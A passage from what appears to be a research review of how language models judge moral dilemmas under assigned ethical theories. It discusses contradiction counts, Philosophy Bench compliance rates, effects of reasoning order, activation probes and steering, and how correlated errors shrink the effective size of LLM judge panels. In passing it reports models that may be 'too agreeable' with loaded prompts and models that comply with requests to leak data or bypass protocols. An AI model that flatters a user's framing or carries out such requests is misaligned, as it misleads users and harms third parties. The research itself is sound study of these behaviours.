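| Dividing money between libraries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Funding care for dying children or a screening clinic | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Dismissing a remorseful employee | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Deontological answers about the mother with dementia had the paper's highest contradiction rate, with seven of nine pairs (78%) in conflict. The mother wakes each morning asking for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. All three of Llama's pairs conflicted, as did two of three for both GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral. Across the experiment, 19 of 108 pairs (18%) conflicted. Llama accounted for ten, GPT-OSS-20B for five and Mistral for four.

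The three dementia prompts differ in more than wording, because they ask about opposite acts and push opposite views of what duty requires. One criticizes the child for lying and "violating the universal duty to always tell the truth". The other two criticize telling the truth, one because it puts a rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person, and the other because it treats honesty as an absolute law. A model that agreed with every prompt would condemn the lie once and the truth twice, so two of the three pairs of verdicts would conflict. Mistral and GPT-OSS-20B both contradicted themselves at exactly this rate. They may have been too agreeable, which is a different fault from misunderstanding deontology.

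Some of the conflicts are also doubtful. In one answer, Llama concluded that the rightness of the lie depends on motivations and consequences. In another, it concluded that the decision depends on long-term consequences and on weighing honesty against protecting the mother from harm. The researchers count these answers as inconsistent because the two conditions don't mean the same thing, but both could be true. Also, at least two of any three yes-or-no verdicts must match, so at least one of Llama's three conflicts about the mother must concern something other than whether the lie is permissible.

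The counts also don't match the paper's worked example of a conflict under virtue ethics. That example comes from Llama's answers about the employee, but the results table lists no conflicts for Llama in that case.

A low conflict rate isn't evidence of faithfulness either. Virtue ethics had the fewest conflicts, 3 in 36 pairs, but an answer that ends with "it depends" rarely contradicts anything. In the employee case, Llama's answer was that dismissal might be the only morally correct option if the company valued strict adherence to its policies. A virtue ethicist would ask whether those policies were just or merciful, because a company can value policies that are cruel.

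None of the prompts told the models to follow a theory, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done so. But one of Llama's answers shows what softening would look like. A prompt about the libraries argued that dividing the money evenly would reduce total library use. Llama acknowledged that favoring the busy branches might be justified on utilitarian grounds, because it could benefit more people, but recommended meeting every branch's needs for the sake of equal access. The same answer would have been unfaithful if Llama had been told to judge as a utilitarian. More information about utilitarianism wouldn't have helped, because Llama had already identified the utilitarian answer.

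### System prompts and conduct

Benedict Brady's Philosophy Bench is closer to a direct test of whether models follow instructions, and it covers larger models. It contains 100 everyday scenarios in which a user asks for something ethically doubtful. The Decoder's *Same prompt, different morals* describes one in which a sales executive demands confidential customer data before a deadline, and another in which a doctor wants to bypass a cancer study's protocol to enroll a child.

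In Brady's *Philosophy Bench*, three models (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) classify the responses by majority vote. A deontological response scores −1, a compromise 0 and a consequentialist response +1. The average shows which way the tested model leans. A model that gave deontological responses in half the cases and consequentialist responses in the other half would average 0, the same as one that always compromised.

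Brady flags refusals and evasions separately, and also calculates an adjusted average:

adjusted average = average × (1 − share of refusals and evasions)

A model with an average of −0.5 that refused or evaded a fifth of the cases would score −0.4. The adjustment stops a model from looking principled merely because it avoids hard cases. But a deontologist may think refusing is the right response to a wrongful request, so the result depends on how the three voting models distinguish a principled refusal from an evasive one.

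The models' own leanings differed greatly. Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would violate a deontological principle, while xAI's Grok 4.2 was the most consequentialist and carried out many requests that other models refused. To test whether models follow an assigned theory, Brady used system prompts (instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request) to push them towards deontology or consequentialism.

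Gemini 3.1 Pro shifted the most. In every model family, deontological instructions made models much more skeptical of consequentialist arguments, while consequentialist instructions had a weaker effect in the other direction. The Decoder reports this difference without figures or an explanation. Brady's repository includes results only for Opus 4.7, so outsiders can't easily calculate the size of the shift for the other models.

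This may be because some models had little room to move. Grok was already strongly consequentialist, so telling it to be more consequentialist couldn't change much. But by that reasoning Claude should have changed more, because it started near the deontological end and had more room to move towards consequentialism.

Safety training is a more plausible explanation than ignorance, since frontier models have almost certainly learned that consequentialists sometimes break rules. Developers train models to refuse harmful or dishonest requests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for instance, sets standards of honesty substantially higher than those in ordinary human ethics. A deontological instruction reinforces this training, but a consequentialist one may require a model to leak data or bypass a protocol, which the training discourages. The model will then probably apply a milder form of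 consequentialism than the prompt calls for.

The result would also fit a model that has a single moral sense and only adjusts its threshold. The case where Ruth can stay out of her neighbour's trouble could help rule this out, because the consequentialist is the stricter judge there. Requests to break a norm for a good result can't provide that contrast.

Acting on a theory is also different from reporting what it implies. A model could refuse to falsify a patient's record and still judge correctly that an act utilitarian would approve of doing so. Developers have good reason to want both behaviors. Philosophy Bench measures what a model is willing to do for the user, so it may underestimate how well the model would serve as a judge of what a given theory implies. Asking each model for the theory's verdict on the same 100 scenarios, without asking it to carry anything out, would show how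 much of the softening remains.

### Reasons given before and after the decision

A model's stated reasons could help show whether it is applying a theory, if they are related to its decision. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, tested whether the reasons change when the model gives them after deciding. They wrote 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. The groups vary in size and in age, gender, social status or fitness. The models chose whom to save without being assigned a theory.

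In one version, the model reasoned step by step and then decided. In the other, it decided and then explained. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the reasons using a list of 16, of which the researchers had classed eight as consequentialist, such as saving the most lives, and eight as deontological, such as treating everyone equally. They then calculated the gap between the two kinds:

gap = consequentialist share of the reasons − deontological share of the reasons

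The gap averaged 0.052 when reasoning came before the decision and 0.230 when it came after. The consequentialist share therefore rose from about 53% to 62%. The table shows this share for each kind of dilemma and how often the models saved the larger group when the groups were unequal.

| Characteristic that varied | Consequentialist reasons, before decision | Consequentialist reasons, after decision | Larger group saved, reasoning first | Larger group saved, deciding first |
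|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 68% | 79% | 78% | 61% |
| Gender | 43% | 50% | 82% | 67% |
| Social status | 48% | 55% | 77% | 63% |
| Fitness | 51% | 62% | 80% | 65% |
| All dilemmas | 53% | 62% | 79% | 64% |

Reasoning before the decision favored deontology, as the paper's abstract says, but only in comparison with the explanations given afterwards. The reasons given before the decision were almost evenly divided.

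Models that decided before reasoning gave more consequentialist reasons but saved the larger group less often. Samway and colleagues suggest that a model forced to answer immediately relies on associations with the people described, then justifies the choice by its outcomes. For example, a model might save one doctor over five criminals and then explain that the doctor will help more people in future.

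This reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out another explanation. Changing the order changed the decisions as well as the reasons, and different decisions need different reasons. Researchers could compare only the dilemmas in which a model made the same choice in both orders. If its reasons still became more consequentialist, the order itself would be responsible.

Across models, how often a model saved the larger group was also generally much more strongly correlated with the reasons it gave before deciding than with those it gave afterwards. This correlation can't show that the reasons caused the choices, but it gives some grounds for asking a per-theory judge to reason before it gives a verdict.

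Before deciding, the same models also gave mainly consequentialist reasons when the subject was age and mainly deontological ones when it was gender. Samway and colleagues suggest that discussions of age often mention life expectancy, while discussions of gender emphasize fairness. A utilitarian applies the same principle to both subjects, so a model that uses whichever vocabulary usually accompanies a subject isn't reasoning from a theory. These models weren't told to be consistent utilitarians, but a judge told to be one would have to avoid this.

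Training also affects which theory a model's reasons resemble. The researchers compared four models before and after preference optimization, which trains a model on examples of better and worse answers. The three larger models became slightly more deontological (the gap fell by 0.05 to 0.15), and the smallest became slightly more consequentialist. This is limited evidence that training contributed to the uneven effect of instructions in Philosophy Bench.

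Samway and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar models that had no special training in reasoning. The reasoning models gave more consequentialist reasons in five of the six pairs and chose to save the larger group more often in all six. The pattern in the table may therefore not hold for other models, since the effect of reasoning before answering seems to depend on how a model learned to reason.

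All these results depend on the list of reasons, and some of its classifications are disputable. It counts rewarding people's past contributions as consequentialist, although what people have already done doesn't affect the outcome of saving them. It counts helping the vulnerable and underprivileged as deontological, although prioritarians, who are usually consequentialists, give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. It also counts treating everyone equally as deontological, but the models that gave this reason more often before deciding tended to save the larger group more often. Samway and colleagues acknowledge that some reasons could belong to either theory.

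*MoReBench* tests more directly whether reasoning influences a decision, by replacing a model's own thinking on 30 dilemmas with an argument written by a philosopher. Depending on the model, the decision changed 1% to 10% of the time when the argument supported the model's original choice, and 81% to 92% of the time when it supported the other choice.

This experiment is close to the check that Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar found in none of the 69 papers they surveyed. It shows that text inserted in place of a model's thinking can determine the decision. It doesn't show that the model's own thinking normally does so, because the inserted arguments ended with a clear recommendation that the model could repeat. For a per-theory judge, a better experiment would remove the recommendation and change one step of the reasoning, such as a Kantian judge's statement that Ruth can't repay the loan.

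### Who decides what the theory implies

Measuring softening requires knowing the theory's unsoftened answer, and Kantians disagree about that answer even in the case of the murderer at the door. Christine Korsgaard, a leading interpreter of Kant, has argued that his universal-law test permits the lie. The murderer conceals his purpose and assumes that nobody suspects him, so he would believe the lie even if everyone lied to murderers. She thinks that the ban on using people merely as means is stricter and does forbid the lie, but that we may depart from this ideal when dealing with evil. So a model that approves of the lie when answering as a Kantian may be softening Kant, or it may be following Korsgaard's interpretation.

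MoReBench-Theory handles such disagreements by putting a definition in the prompt, so that the model and the rubric writers work from the same text. This is much better than supplying only a theory's name, but it doesn't settle every case. Its definition of Kantian deontology forbids acting on principles that one can't consistently want everyone to follow, and includes a duty to promote other people's happiness. The definition has no explicit rule about lying, so Kant and Korsgaard could both accept most of it and still disagree about whether one may lie to the murderer.

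The other definitions also leave gaps. The definition of Benthamite utilitarianism lets well-being mean happiness, satisfied preferences or fulfilled needs, though Bentham counted only pleasure and pain. The definition of virtue ethics tells the model to do what a truly virtuous person would do. Where a definition doesn't settle a question, the rubric writer decides what counts as good reasoning based on their own view. A second expert's review limits any one person's influence, but both experts could miss the same problem.

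The instructions to those experts may also have favored softened answers. The experts were supposed to remove criteria that assume claims a substantial share of moral philosophers reject. This instruction makes sense for the main benchmark, which is meant to be neutral between theories, but if the experts also applied it to the theory set, they would have removed the criteria that distinguish a strict Kantian or a strict utilitarian from everyone else. The rubrics also include a category for avoiding illegal or harmful advice. An act utilitarian would sometimes recommend breaking the law, and a rubric that penalized this would reward the model for abandoning the theory.

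Taking the majority view of a larger group of philosophers has a similar drawback, because people who defend a theory often revise it to avoid the conclusions critics find most objectionable, which tends to bring it closer to common sense. A majority of Kantians may well permit lying to the murderer. If so, the majority answer is also the popular one, and evaluators can no longer use the case to distinguish a model that follows the theory from one that tells people what they find acceptable.

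Researchers can test both Kant's and Korsgaard's versions instead of choosing between them. One prompt would define truthfulness as an unconditional duty, owed even to murderers, and the other as a duty that lapses when someone seeks the truth in order to do wrong. The facts of the case would stay the same. A faithful judge would forbid the lie under the first definition and permit it under the second, while a model that softens the theory would permit it under both. Repeating the test with the hospital receptionist's lie would show whether the judge can apply each definition to a case that isn't already famous. The philosophers setting the answers would only have to agree on what each definition implies, which is probably easier than agreeing on what Kant should have concluded.

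## Are the theories separate inside the model?

A model's verdicts and stated reasons don't fully show how it judges, so some researchers have looked for the theories in its activations, the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into an answer. If a model judges separately as a utilitarian and as a Kantian, the two judgements should appear as different patterns in the activations, but if it has one moral sense, the same pattern should appear whichever theory it is asked to apply.

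This work requires access to a model's internals, so it uses open models. The ones discussed here date from 2023 to 2025, and the largest has 72 billion parameters.

### How a probe works

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. Each layer represents every word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, 8,192 of them in Llama-3.3-70B. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these lists while leaving the model itself unchanged. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

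P(yes) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the list of numbers, *w* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. Suppose a layer had only two numbers per text, the weights were 2 and −1, and *b* was 0. A text with the numbers 1.5 and 1 would have a weighted total of 2, which σ converts to 88%. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels. The weights then define a direction in the space of activations, with "yes" items further along it than "no" items.

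A successful probe shows that a weighted sum of the activations can extract the information, but the model may not use that information.

Researchers can compare what two probes have found by measuring transfer, which is how well a probe trained on one task works on another. If the model's answers to both tasks depend on the same sense of acceptability, we might expect a probe that found it in one task to work on the other. Failure would suggest that the model represents the two tasks differently.

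### Uneven transfer in six models

Xu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the five parts of ETHICS, at every layer of six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes did well on the parts they were trained on. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy reached 95% on virtue ethics and 84% on utilitarianism.

They then tested every probe on all five parts, using a layer about 65% of the way through each model, where transfer was strongest. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe classified 67% of the virtue items correctly, but the commonsense probe classified only 51% of the justice items correctly, which is about chance. The pattern varied between models. Virtue ethics was separate from the other parts in both the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen-2.5, while in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B the commonsense probe failed on every other part.

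Xu and colleagues argue that the uneven results rule out a single good/bad dimension, which would have made transfer uniform. They also found that the probes' confidence stayed high when their answers were wrong. In some failed transfers, the gap between confidence and accuracy exceeded 0.4. A probe with an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 51%, for example, would have a gap of 0.44. They conclude that the model represents the theories differently but with overlapping features, which cause the probes to err.

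### Why one moral sense could also transfer unevenly

The argument from uneven transfer does not work, because the five parts differ in the kinds of text they contain and in the question Xu and colleagues asked about each, as well as in their theories.

| ETHICS part | Question in the prompt | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Which is preferable? | Whether option A is the pleasant one |
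| Deontology | Should this scenario occur? | Whether an excuse or duty is reasonable |
| Virtue ethics | Does this behavior reflect this trait? | Whether the trait word fits |
| Justice | Is this scenario just? | Whether a reason or claim is justified |
| Commonsense morality | Is this morally acceptable? | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong |

Suppose a model has only one moral sense, and a probe trained on the commonsense items finds it. The probe would be little help with virtue ethics. If a character steals a purse, the correct answer is "yes" for the trait "dishonest" and "no" for "honest", although the theft is equally bad in both items. The probe would also be little help with the utilitarian pairs. Xu and colleagues randomly chose which scenario to call A, so the label depends on how the two scenarios compare rather than on how acceptable the whole text is. The probe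 would therefore transfer unevenly across the theories even though the model has only one moral sense.

The failure on justice is harder to explain this way, since the justice and commonsense labels both seem close to ordinary acceptability. But a probe that has found the right direction can still fail on an unfamiliar format. Suppose the commonsense probe's totals would be +2 for justified items and −2 for unjustified ones, but the wording of the justice prompts adds 5 to every total. The totals become 7 and 3, so the probe classifies every item as acceptable, with an average confidence of about 98%. If half the items are justified, its accuracy is 50% and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.48. Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern, including the overconfidence. Yet the probe ranks every justified item above every unjustified one. Measuring how well the probes rank items, as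 well as their accuracy, would show whether this happened.

The successful transfer from deontology to virtue ethics is also doubtful. In ETHICS, only one virtue item in five has the answer "yes". If the test kept that mix, a probe that always answered "no" would score 80%, and one that answered "yes" to a random 22% of items would score 67%. The virtue probe's own 95% would be only 15 points better than a constant answer, while the utilitarian probe's 84% would be 34 points better, because the two answers to utilitarian items are equally common.

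Xu and colleagues later ran further checks and reported the results as limitations. When they reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions for the two versions were only weakly correlated, so the probes partly depend on the wording of the ETHICS templates. They also tried activation steering, adding a direction to a model's activations while it runs. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether the model preferred answer A or B, but didn't make its ethical answers more accurate. Every prompt requires an answer of A or B, so the probes may partly detect which letter the model is about to give.

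They still think the uneven transfer accurately describes how the probes behave. That seems fair, but the uneven transfer doesn't rule out a single moral sense in the model, because a model with one could produce the same pattern.

### When two probes disagree

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model gives less stable answers when its deontology and utilitarian probes disagree. They calculated a conflict score for each scenario:

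*C* = |*p*_d − *p*_u| × min(*c*_d, *c*_u)

The deontology probe gives a probability *p*_d and the utilitarian probe gives *p*_u. Each probe's confidence is *c* = 2|*p* − 0.5|, which is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and 1 when *p* is 0 or 1. If the deontology probe gives 0.1 and the utilitarian probe gives 0.9, the probabilities differ by 0.8 and both confidences are 0.8, so *C* = 0.64. If the utilitarian probe gives 0.55 instead, the difference is 0.45 and that probe's confidence is 0.1, so *C* falls to 0.045.

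Xu and colleagues selected scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores and had each model answer each one ten times. They measured instability by entropy, which is 0 if all ten answers match, 0.47 if they split nine to one, and 1 if they split evenly. The correlation between conflict and entropy was 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B and 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Squaring these figures suggests that conflict accounts for 8 to 13% of the variation in entropy. Even this may be too high for scenarios in general, because leaving out the middle half usually strengthens a correlation. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that difficult scenarios could make the probes less reliable and the answers less stable without the conflict causing the instability.

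The score is also hard to interpret. The utilitarian probe learned to predict whether option A is the more pleasant of two scenarios. A deontology item has no second scenario, so it isn't clear what the probe's output means there. Two probes can therefore give conflicting outputs that don't represent a disagreement between a utilitarian and a deontologist about an act.

One result seems to favor the single-moral-sense hypothesis. In Llama-3.3-70B, nearly half of the scenarios had no conflict between the probes. Xu and colleagues suggest that the theories' representations may have partly merged into a simpler distinction between acceptable and unacceptable. But agreement between these probes is hard to interpret, for the same reason that disagreement is.

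### The same scenario with different labels

A better test would label the same texts according to every theory. Each text would describe one act, and the prompt would always ask the same question without naming a theory. The utilitarian and Kantian labels would differ both for Ruth's false promise and for her decision to stay out of it. Researchers would also include acts that both theories permit and acts that both forbid, with equal numbers in all four groups, so that neither label helps predict the other.

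Researchers could train a utilitarian probe and a Kantian probe on the same activations. If the activations contained only one sense of acceptability, both probes would learn it and give the same verdict even in cases where the theories disagree. Only one probe would match its own theory in each of those cases, so their accuracies on them would add up to about 100%. If the model represented both theories' verdicts, both accuracies could approach 100%.

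Even then, a probe might compute a verdict that the model itself never computed. Activations also encode plain facts, such as whether someone lies and how many people benefit, and a weighted sum of these could approximate utilitarianism. Researchers could check for this by training another probe on an invented theory, such as one that permits an act only if it helps someone and takes place outdoors. If that probe did just as well, the utilitarian probe's success would be weak evidence that the model had learned to make utilitarian judgments.

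*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment, which used scenarios from ETHICS and two other datasets about everyday morality. Some questions asked whether an act was acceptable given a stated rule, and others asked whether it was acceptable "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". Shi made "acceptable" the correct answer equally often under both framings.

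In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Shi found one direction that tracked the framing and another that tracked the correct answer. The table gives the correlations for Qwen2.5-7B at the tenth of its 28 layers.

| Direction | Correlation with framing | Correlation with correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Framing direction | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Answer direction | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The separation was greatest 34 to 47% of the way through the models, though in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B both directions could be recovered at nearly every layer.

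Shi concludes that the models don't place framing and verdict on a single scale of strictness. This seems right, but it isn't evidence against a single moral sense. The same answer direction worked for rule-framed and consequence-framed questions, as one would expect if a model had one judgement of acceptability and two vocabularies for expressing it. The probes were also unlikely to find anything else, because their training labels came from the original datasets and not from applying two theories to the same act.

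The framing direction seems to depend heavily on wording. On 32 new questions that Shi wrote by hand, the probe identified the framing 59% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing, while a simple keyword detector scored 75%. A probe trained on the other sources scored 52% on ETHICS deontology items, where both framings open with the same words. Shi avoids calling the framings deontological and utilitarian, because a model that separates them has "distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory".

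Steering along the framing direction changed the verdicts. Shi measured the effect as the change in log-odds of words such as "acceptable" and "yes" against their opposites. In Qwen, steering raised the log-odds by 2.0 to 2.9 on rule-framed questions, which multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by roughly 8 to 18. Steering the opposite way lowered them by 0.6 to 1.4 on consequence-framed questions. However, another set of results in the paper, for the same layer and strength, shows a fall of 1.1 on a group of questions where the main results show a rise of 2.0, so it is unclear whether steering along this direction makes approval more or less likely. Removing both directions had almost no effect, so the model doesn't seem to depend on them.

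The hand-written questions include ten pairs that resemble the control described above. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of medicine for either a ten-year-old or a 70-year-old who was first on the waiting list. Giving the dose to the older patient counts as acceptable in the version stating that the first-come-first-served rule must be followed, but as unacceptable in the version stating that the child would gain about 60 more years of life.

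Steering raised the number of correct answers to the rule-framed questions from four to seven out of ten and left the number for the consequence-framed questions at eight. Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed answers under both framings. But it might have changed only the rule-framed answers if the model was less sure of them. A push of 2.6 in log-odds would flip an answer at −1 but not one at −5. With so few questions, the difference could also be due to chance. If three changes fell at random among the 20 questions, all three would be on rule-framed questions about one time in ten.

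These questions are also easier than a per-theory judge's task, because each one states the consideration that is supposed to settle it. The model doesn't have to work out which facts matter under a theory. Several hundred pairs with neutral wording would be a much better test.

### Shared and separate parts

A model could also represent moral ideas in ways that partly overlap. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for this with six probes, mainly in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model. Each probe was trained to distinguish sentences about one moral concern from matched neutral sentences. The six concerns were care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity, which are the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account. They are topics of moral concern, not theories of what makes an act right.

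Reblitz-Richardson compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.26 for the six moral concerns, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and grammaticality. The moral directions are therefore related but distinct. If each consisted of a common part and a part of its own, the common part would make up about a quarter of its squared length. That common part may reflect emotion rather than morality, since sentences about cruelty or betrayal are also more emotional than neutral ones. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't rule this out.

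Separate directions for moral concerns don't imply separate directions for ethical theories. A model with a single moral sense could easily have separate directions for cruelty and betrayal, because it would have to recognize them to disapprove of them. A faithful utilitarian or Kantian judge would also have to recognize them.

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on dilemmas in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse who breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain. The directions for the two concerns explained about 12% of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for unrelated concerns. Reblitz-Richardson interprets most of the remainder as a representation of the conflict itself. But much of it could be noise, because each dilemma probe was trained on only 16 pairs of sentences. The probes distinguished dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they can't show which concern the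 model would favor.

*Where Paths Split* looks for points where a model's processing of two theories divides. In each layer, it examines the attention heads, which carry information between words, and the feed-forward units, which transform the information at each word. The researchers used probes to find heads whose outputs predicted the labels in the utilitarian or deontology part of ETHICS. In one middle layer of LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, 23 of the 32 heads predicted the labels in both parts. The researchers call a layer a branch point if the two theories share heads in this way but use different feed-forward units.

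The shared heads may reflect a general moral sense or skills that both tasks require. The evidence for separate units is weak because of how the researchers chose them. They selected any unit whose alignment with the model's output for the word "utilitarianism" or "deontology" was at least half a standard deviation above the layer's average. If the scores follow a bell curve, this rule selects about 31% of units for any word. Two unrelated words would then share about 9% of the units by chance, close to the 10% that the two theories shared. The settings also counted a layer as a branch point unless its two sets of units were identical. Unrelated words would probably have produced similar branch points, so the split doesn't show that the model computes two kinds of moral judgement.

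### A theory's vocabulary and its verdict

Steering at the branch points changed which theory the models named. Before steering, LLaMA-2 had a 62% chance of naming utilitarianism instead of deontology. Blocking signals from the shared heads to the deontology units raised this to 84%, and blocking signals to the utilitarian units lowered it to 20%. The method was less reliable in Vicuna-7B, where the attempt to favor utilitarianism lowered the chance of naming it from 81% to 61%.

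They also developed a finer control that lets a user choose the balance between the theories. It makes the smallest change to the activations that satisfies

(*d* − *u*) · *h*′ = log(α_D / α_U)

Here *d* and *u* are the deontological and utilitarian directions, *h*′ is the changed activations, and α_D and α_U are the chosen weights. For a balance of 80% utilitarian and 20% deontological, the right-hand side is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39, so the activations must lie 1.39 units further along the utilitarian direction than along the deontological one. In LLaMA-2, the average probability of naming utilitarianism was within five percentage points of the target at every setting.

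This gives precise control over which theory the model names, but the model gave its verdict first and named a theory only in its reason. A steered model could therefore keep the same verdict and change only the theory and the reason. The researchers don't report how often the verdicts changed, although they could count this from their existing outputs.

The steering affected more than the name. Human raters found that the reason suited the named theory in 81% of LLaMA-2's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. Without naming either theory, the researchers also asked LLaMA-2 to choose between two general principles, never violating rights and maximizing welfare. When they set the balance to 80% utilitarian, it chose welfare 88% of the time. But a model can endorse maximizing welfare and write suitable reasons without working out which act would maximize it.

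A model can associate "duty" with Kant's theory and "welfare" with Bentham's without being able to test Ruth's maxim or compare the well-being that her options would produce. Any model that can write a competent essay on ethics must represent this vocabulary somewhere. Finding that representation therefore doesn't count against the single-moral-sense hypothesis, which allows each theory to have its own wording.

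The same difficulty affects a study of theories in models' written reasoning. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B reason about 1,200 scenarios in four steps, without telling them which theory to use. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five theories according to how much the text drew on each. The leading theory changed between consecutive steps 55 to 58% of the time. But the leading theory averaged only 36 points, so many of these changes may be small shifts within a mixed argument.

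Huang and colleagues trained probes on Llama and Qwen to predict this mixture of theories. Compared with a baseline given only the step, the probes had 22% lower error in Llama and 17% lower error in Qwen. Many layers gave similar results, so the information isn't confined to one layer. But the mixture scores came from text that the model had just written, and the probes read the model's activations at the end of that text, so they may have detected the text's vocabulary.

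The study also suggests that a layer where a probe can read the mixture isn't necessarily a good place to change it. The mixture was easiest to read at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 in Qwen. Among the layers they tested, Huang and colleagues estimated that steering would reduce switching most at layer 6 in Llama and layer 1 in Qwen. These estimates are rough because they come from adding a direction to stored activations without generating new text. Without steering, reasoning that stayed with one theory was slightly more accurate in both models. Steering during generation increased this advantage in Qwen but removed it in Llama. Part of the difference may come from the steered models' lower numerical precision.

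Researchers could use the poor-lender and new-job versions of Ruth's case to test whether the model reaches its verdicts differently under each theory, rather than just using different vocabulary. They would prompt it to judge as an act utilitarian, once with the rich lender and once with the poor one, and copy the activations that represent the lender's circumstances from the second run into the first. If the model computes total well-being, its recommendation should change from lying to staying out. Under a Kantian prompt, copying the same kind of activations should leave the verdict on the promise unchanged, but copying activations from the new-job version should reverse it. If the model has only one moral sense, each change should have much the same effect whichever theory the prompt names.

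## What combining verdicts does when the judges share one view

A rule for combining verdicts uses only the judges' scores. Those scores can be the same whether five theories happen to agree or one moral view is applied five times, so how far to trust the result depends on how the judges are related. Each rule rests on a different assumption about that relationship.

| Rule | What it treats the judges as | Result when they share one view |
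|---|---|---|
| MEC | Speakers for rival theories, weighted by credence | The shared view, whatever the credences |
| Majority vote | Voters who make separate mistakes | The shared view, apparently unanimous |
| Dempster's rule | Independent evidence about one question | The shared view, with added confidence |
| Moral parliament | Delegates who want different things | The shared view, with nothing to bargain over |
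| Reliability-weighted consensus | Noisy reporters of one hidden answer | The shared view, with little weight for any judge that departs from it |

MEC treats the judges' scores as measures of what different theories value, not as evidence for one conclusion, so it doesn't need the judges to be independent. But each score must come from the theory whose credence multiplies it. Similarly, the parliament that Ouwerx and colleagues designed needs each delegate to have its own stance. Dempster's rule, which Dubey and colleagues used, does require independent judges. Debate can undermine all of these assumptions, because judges that start with different views may conform to one another.

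### How many judges a panel is worth

Statisticians measure how much shared mistakes weaken a panel by its effective number of judges, which is the number of independent judges whose average would be as precise as the panel's.

Suppose there are *n* judges, each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of the errors contains *n* terms of σ², one for each judge, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average:

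variance of the average = (σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

The average of *m* independent judges has variance σ²/*m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Five judges with a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind hardly helps, because *m* can never exceed 1/ρ. A thousand of these judges would count as only about 1.25.

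Panels of language models share many mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models which of two responses was better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product labels for online shops.

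| Panel | Judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| SynthAVE | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading closed models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

The three closed models (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. In Kohli's experiment, the majority was right 72% of the time, while a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) used the same kind of task and found that 32 judges supplied only about two independent votes.

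Many per-theory panels use one model with several prompts, so it matters whether a new prompt makes a judge more independent. Kohli found that rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the answers left the effective number at about 2.2, and that asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. But Kohli kept the question the same across these prompts, while a per-theory panel changes the question by naming a different moral theory in each prompt. Kohli also didn't test prompts that assign a persona.

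Using models from different companies may help somewhat, but the evidence is mixed. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Kohli found a much smaller difference, about 0.44 versus 0.39, and each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different companies.

### Theories that agree and judges that err together

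In these studies every question has one reference answer, and ρ measures how much the judges tend to get it wrong together. Judges applying rival moral theories aren't all estimating the same answer. A Kantian judge that forbids Ruth's lie and a utilitarian judge that recommends it can both be right about what their theories imply.

It helps to divide a judge's verdict into two parts:

verdict = what the theory implies + the judge's error

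Verdicts can correlate because the theories imply the same thing. This is harmless and should happen often. For example, Kantians and utilitarians both condemn torturing a child for fun. Verdicts can also correlate because the judges make the same errors, such as replacing each theory's answer with common sense. We can't tell which cause is responsible from an effective number of judges calculated from the verdicts alone.

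Suppose five judges assess 100 acts and each approves half of them. If each judge faithfully applies a different theory, and each theory departs from the other four on a different set of five acts, then any two judges disagree on ten acts and agree on 90, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Five copies of a single moral sense, each making careless mistakes on a different set of five acts, could produce exactly the same table of verdicts, and therefore the same correlation and effective number of judges, 1.2.

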